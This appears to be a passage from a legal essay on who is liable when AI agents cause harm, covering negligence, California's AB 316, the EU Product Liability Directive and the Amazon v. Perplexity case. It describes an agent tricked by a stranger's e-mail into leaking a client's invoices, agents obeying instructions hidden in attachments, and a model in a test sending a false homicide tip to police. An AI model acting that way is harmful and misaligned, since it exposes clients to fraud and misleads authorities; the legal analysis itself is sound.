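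The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and doesn't bind other courts. It also concerned a chatbot that only answered questions. But the reasoning applies at least as strongly to an agent with a company mailbox, since a client has no second web page to check the agent's e-mails against.

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), by contrast, a Georgia court ruled for the model provider. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. OpenAI won partly because it had warned users about errors and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. Such warnings help a provider whose users know they are talking to a chatbot, but they would help the design firm less, because its clients never agreed to the provider's terms and may take an e-mail from the firm at face value.

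A platform can also become a legal agent, even though its software can't. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a California federal court in 2024 allowed a man to proceed with discrimination claims against Workday, whose software screened job applicants for employers. The judge reasoned that the employers had delegated to Workday a task they would normally do themselves. The ruling was preliminary and rested on anti-discrimination law, so it doesn't establish a general rule for platforms.

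### Negligence by the owner

Someone who has no contract with the firm may still claim that it was negligent. California's basic rule makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill" (California Legislature, 2025). A claimant has to prove that the firm owed her a duty of care, that it fell below a reasonable standard, that this caused the harm, and that she suffered a loss.

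With an AI agent, the argument will mostly be about what a reasonable owner would have done. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the chance of harm without it, and L is the size of the harm. The partner's rule for choosing which actions to approve is nearly the same, except that she counted the firm's losses and a court would count the client's too. If checking an e-mail costs $2 and prevents an average loss of $72 to a client, the firm will have trouble defending its decision to skip the check.

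Published failures make it harder for owners to argue that an agent's behavior was unexpected. In 2025, an owner could perhaps have said that nobody expected an agent to hand over e-mails to a stranger who asked politely. That excuse has been much weaker since February 2026, when Bau Lab's agent Ash did so.

American courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses caused by negligence when the parties have no contract or special relationship. A client will therefore usually do better to rely on a promise in her contract with the firm.

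### California's AB 316

A defendant might also argue that the AI acted on its own, so the defendant's carelessness did not cause the harm. California's AB 316 has barred this argument since 1 January 2026. The bill passed its final vote in the state assembly 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

California's Civil Code section 1714.46 bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from arguing in defence that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". This covers the design firm, the platform and the model provider. They can still present any other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

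The industry group TechNet objected that the bill would create strict liability (liability without fault) and rule out arguments about foreseeability and user error. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) records this objection alongside amendments that expressly preserve most of those arguments. The claimant still has to prove her case, so TechNet's objection overstates the effect of the final text. Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right.

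The California Legislature's analysis also notes that nobody had tested the autonomy defence in court when the bill passed. The bill may therefore have little practical effect. A defendant can no longer argue that the agent decided by itself, but can still argue that no one could have foreseen what it would do, and a court may find the two arguments hard to separate. The agent's test results and earlier errors would help the court separate them, because they show what its owner or developer had reason to expect.

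### Defective products

Under US product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective design or a missing warning even if it was careful in other ways. Whether software counts as a product is still disputed. In May 2025, a Florida federal judge let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the death of a teenager. The parties later settled.

These rules mainly cover injury and damage to property. Most of what the invoice agent can do wrong costs money or exposes information, so the rules would be little help to its clients.

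The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's computer or in the cloud. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers older ones. If an update substantially changes an older agent, the new rules can apply from then on.

The platform would normally be the manufacturer, and the model provider could be liable as the maker of a defective component. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a product it sells is liable if that product is defective. A manufacturer also remains responsible for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply security updates.

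The directive makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. These rules matter for AI agents because the platform often has the only full record of what the model received.

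But only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage: death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Property and data used only for professional purposes don't count. If a personal agent deletes a family's photographs, the family may have a claim for the cost of restoring them. If the invoice agent sends a client's data to a stranger, the data is still intact, so the client can claim under the directive only if the leak causes one of the listed kinds of harm.

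Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's government, for example, approved a bill in December 2025 to replace the country's product liability act. A directive doesn't by itself let one private party sue another, so a claimant in a country that missed the deadline may have to use the older rules. Countries can choose whether to keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time, and AI companies are likely to use that defence.

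In 2025, the European Commission dropped a separate AI liability proposal that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. Those claims still depend largely on each country's own rules.

### Proposals for a different rule

Some scholars want to change who pays, and they disagree about how much fault should matter. Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), argues for strict liability for the most dangerous AI systems, as American law already imposes on people who use explosives. An injured person would then not have to prove that the company was careless, which is hard when the company has all the records. Weil is concerned with catastrophes, and his argument is weaker for smaller losses, such as one from a forged invoice. If a platform had to pay for every such loss, it would pay even when an owner had switched off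 its safeguards, and it would probably raise prices or remove useful features.

In *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), Anat Lior compares an AI system to an employee. An employer is generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it supervised them well. Applying this rule to AI agents would help clients, who could claim compensation directly from the firm that benefits from the agent's work. But the employer is normally liable only if the employee did something wrong, so courts would have to decide whether a program was careless. They would also have to decide when an agent that obeys a stranger's e-mail is still acting in the course of its work.

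In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin avoid the question of the program's state of mind. They would judge an AI system's behaviour by an objective standard and hold the people and companies behind it responsible when it falls short. A court would ask what a reasonable person would have done in the agent's place. This test works well when an agent offers a discount. It works less well when an agent follows instructions hidden in an attachment, because a human clerk would never see them. If courts compared the agent with other agents instead, a weakness they all share would count as reasonable.

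For the invoice agent, the objective standard seems the most useful of these ideas, provided it covers the whole arrangement. A reasonable firm might use a model that sometimes obeys hostile e-mails, but it wouldn't also let that model send client data to anyone without a check.

### A user's permission and a website's

An agent can do exactly what its owner wants on a website whose operator has forbidden the agent to use it. The leading American case concerns Comet, the AI company Perplexity's browser, whose assistant can shop on Amazon through a user's account.

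Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and stay on public pages. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it wouldn't authorise Perplexity's AI products, and Perplexity declined to use an identifying label that would have let Amazon block the assistant. Amazon's lawyer then demanded that Perplexity stop, and Kaba's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) accuses the company of intruding "covertly". Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

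On 9 March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. She found that it had entered them "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon", according to Courthouse News.

A federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, cancelled that order on 4 August. Its reasoning depended on how the assistant works, which Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes:

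1. The user asks for a product, and the assistant takes screenshots of the browser on her computer.
2. It sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step.
3. Her browser carries out the instructions, so only her computer communicates with Amazon.

The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon. According to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, Perplexity had compared its assistant to a browser that fills in an address automatically, while Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers were directing each step. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, reports that the court considered the assistant "a tool, not a person". The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminals.

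The decision covers only a temporary order and two anti-hacking laws, and leaves open claims based on contract or other wrongs. The court notes in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether this leaves users legally exposed. It may well, since they are the ones who agreed to the terms.

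On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest bid to block Perplexity and left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then amended its lawsuit. At a hearing on 20 November, the district judge indicated that a claim about conduct by Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). By 1 December, the judge had dismissed parts of the lawsuit but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

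Where the container runs matters more here than it does for most other harms. An agent such as Muse runs on its platform's machines, so the platform's computers may connect to the website without going through the user's computer. Cooley expects such agents to carry more legal risk. If the design firm runs its container on a rented server, the firm is more clearly the one accessing the site, and it may be held responsible for breaking the site's terms. The partner should therefore read the terms of any site where the agent logs in, as she has to do with her bank's.

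### A client's data in a stranger's hands

Suppose a stranger e-mails the invoice agent, claims to be a client's new accountant and asks for copies of her invoices. The agent sends him 36 invoices, which show her address, her projects and the firm's invoice numbers. A week later he sends her a convincing bill in the firm's name. She pays him $9,000 and later wants it back.

| Against | What she would have to show | Records that would help to decide it |
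|---|---|---|
| The firm | It promised to keep her data confidential and broke the promise, or it set up the agent carelessly | Her contract, the permissions in force that day, the approval settings, earlier warnings |
| The platform | The harness was defective, or the platform was careless, and this caused the leak | The harness version, its documentation, bug reports, the log of the tool call |
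| The model provider | The model was less safe than it reasonably should have been, and a safer one would have prevented the leak | The exact model version, the full prompt, the provider's test results |
| The stranger | He lied to get the data and the money | E-mail headers, his account's registration details, the bank account that received the $9,000 |

Her claim against the firm is the simplest. If the firm promised confidentiality without exceptions, she may not need to prove carelessness. She does have to connect the leak to the payment, which would be easier if the false bill used an invoice number that appears only in the leaked documents.

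Whether responsibility falls on the firm or the platform then depends largely on what the log shows. If the permissions table let only known clients receive their own invoices, but the harness sent them to an unknown address, the platform has a serious problem. If the partner had switched that check off because it was slowing the agent down, the firm has the problem instead. The log has to include the settings at the time, as well as the e-mail, for anyone to tell these cases apart.

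The model provider is the hardest of the three companies to hold liable. The firm could rerun the prompt twenty times on the same model and on others. If the model sent the invoices in 18 runs and competing models refused in nearly all of theirs, the client has some evidence that the model was unusually weak. The provider will answer that no model resists every such e-mail, that it said so in its documentation, and that the harness should have blocked the message. That is a good defense unless the provider had promised more or had quietly replaced the model with a worse one.

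The stranger is clearly at fault, though it may not be possible to find him. Fraud law fits his conduct better than the CFAA does, because the Ninth Circuit reads "access" as entering a computer system and he only sent an e-mail. He deceived a machine, which English law has explicitly covered since 2006. A false statement to an automated system can count as fraud there even if no human receives it.

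If a California court finds both the firm and the platform negligent, and attributes 10% of the fault to the client because she paid without checking, she can recover $8,100. For financial losses, California generally lets her collect the whole amount from either defendant, which can then seek a contribution from the other. Under AB 316, neither defendant can use the agent's autonomy as a defense, but each can still argue that the other was at fault.

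The firm's contract with the platform may limit what it can recover. If the contract caps claims at a year's fees, and the firm pays $50 a month, it might recover $600 and bear the other $7,500. Its insurance may not cover that loss, because American insurers have had standard wording since January 2026 for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. The partner should check the contract and the insurance policy before she connects the mailbox.

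If the European Union's data protection regulation applies, the firm must also report the leak to the authorities, generally within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the leak is unlikely to put the client at risk. If an agent sends the invoices on Friday night and records this in a log that nobody reads, people could dispute when the 72 hours began.

### Offences that require a person's knowledge

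Many offences require knowledge or intent. Stockopedia reports that John Hinderaker, an Arizona district judge who sat on the appeals panel in the Amazon case, asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The court avoided the question by treating the assistant as the user's tool. This approach works when the user knows what the assistant is doing, but it fails when nobody knows.

Pennsylvania, for example, makes it an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime when you know you have none. The false homicide tip that the model sent in Anthropic's test matches this conduct, but the model isn't a person who can commit the offence. Its developers didn't have the required knowledge either, because apparently no person knew about the tip when the model sent it. AB 316 doesn't change this, because it only removes a defence in civil claims.

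Courts could attribute the agent's "knowledge" to its owner, as they often attribute an employee's knowledge to a company. This would close the gap, but courts could then convict a partner of fraud for a sentence her agent generated while she was asleep. Legislators could instead make it an offence to run an agent recklessly, or to fail to report serious harm after discovering it. Those rules would punish owners for what they themselves did or failed to do, which is much easier to defend.

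Existing law covers an owner who deliberately avoids learning what her agent is doing. In 2011 the US Supreme Court described wilful blindness as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. An owner who turns off her agent's log because she suspects the agent is deceiving customers could meet that test. An owner who simply never reads the log is careless, but carelessness is usually not enough for an offence that requires knowledge.

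The partner's legal position changes once someone tells her what the agent is doing. If a client complains on Monday that the agent is sending false invoices, and she reads the complaint but leaves the agent running until Friday, a prosecutor can rely on her own knowledge instead of having to attribute knowledge to the model. The firm should therefore record when a person opened each alert or complaint and what that person did next.
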